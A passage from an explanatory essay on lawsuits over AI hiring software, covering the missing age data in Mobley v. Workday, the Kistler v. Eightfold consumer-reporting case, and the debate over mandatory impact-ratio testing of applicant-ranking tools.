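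After more than three years, the plaintiffs in the best-known lawsuit over hiring software apparently still can't calculate an impact ratio for applicants over 40. According to the filings, the data they obtained contains no ages, so their expert could not analyze age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday does offer one comparison. The plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is reasonable evidence that the software doesn't explain most of the rejections, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect. If a feature lowered an older applicant's chance of an interview from 3% to 2%, almost every application would still end in rejection or silence at both sets of employers.

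A better test would compare the gaps between younger and older applicants. In this invented example, employers with the feature interview 10% of applicants under 40 and 7% of those over 40, while employers without it interview 10% and 8%. The estimated effect of the feature is

$$(10-7)-(10-8)=1\text{ percentage point}$$

provided that the two sets of employers would otherwise have had the same gap. That requires customers' records and applicants' ages, although graduation dates could stand in for many of the missing ages. An expert with access to the software could also submit matched resumes that differ only in their dates. This would show whether the dates change a grade without using any customer's data, but not how many people lost interviews.

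Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, and few could afford the statistical work. A ruling for the plaintiffs would let the group case continue, but the data would still be missing.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, was filed in California in January 2026 under consumer-reporting law, which also covers credit reports. The plaintiffs object that applicants can't see or dispute the profiles and scores that Eightfold gives employers. Newser's *Job Seekers Sue Over AI Company's Screening Tech* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers want Eightfold and its clients to disclose what data they use and how they produce the rankings.

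If the plaintiffs win, an applicant might learn that Eightfold gave her a score of 2 out of 5 and correct a mistake about her work history. She still couldn't tell whether her name or college had lowered her score. Researchers could ask many applicants to share their reports, but the volunteers might not be typical of all applicants.

### The dispute over mandatory outcome testing

The privilege ruling in *Mobley* strengthens the case for mandatory testing. Beeler protected Workday's tests partly because the company had run them for legal advice and had not submitted the data to a regulator. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction to get the same protection. If many companies do this, voluntary testing may improve some products but will rarely inform applicants. A law that required companies to file their test results would make those results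 much harder to keep confidential.

The main objection is that employers judged by group outcomes will start to manage those outcomes. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the EEOC's guidelines push employers toward decisions based on race, and calls them a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". An employer with an impact ratio of 0.75 could improve its software, but it could also quietly favor applicants by race or abandon a tool that predicts job performance well. Federal law has banned adjusting test scores by race or sex since 1991, so an open quota of that kind would be illegal, but a quiet preference is much harder to detect.

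People can disagree about even lawful ways of improving an impact ratio. Pymetrics discards models that fail the four-fifths rule on its reference group. Supporters can argue that this finds an equally useful model that does less harm, while critics can argue that it lets race influence which traits an employer rewards. Much of the disagreement depends on why the gap exists, which an impact ratio does not show. If a model favors skills that the job requires and one group has them less often, forcing the selection rates together makes the ranking less accurate. If it favors common names or a style of writing, removing that effect makes the ranking more accurate.

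Lawmakers could require measurement without requiring equal results, as New York does by setting no pass mark. Critics could fairly object that publishing the results creates much the same pressure to equalize them, because a low impact ratio exposes employers to lawsuits. Requiring employers to test rankers with matched resumes would avoid most of this objection, since an employer can fix the effect of a name without balancing results across groups. Supporters of outcome testing would still want impact ratios, to catch the effects of proxies.
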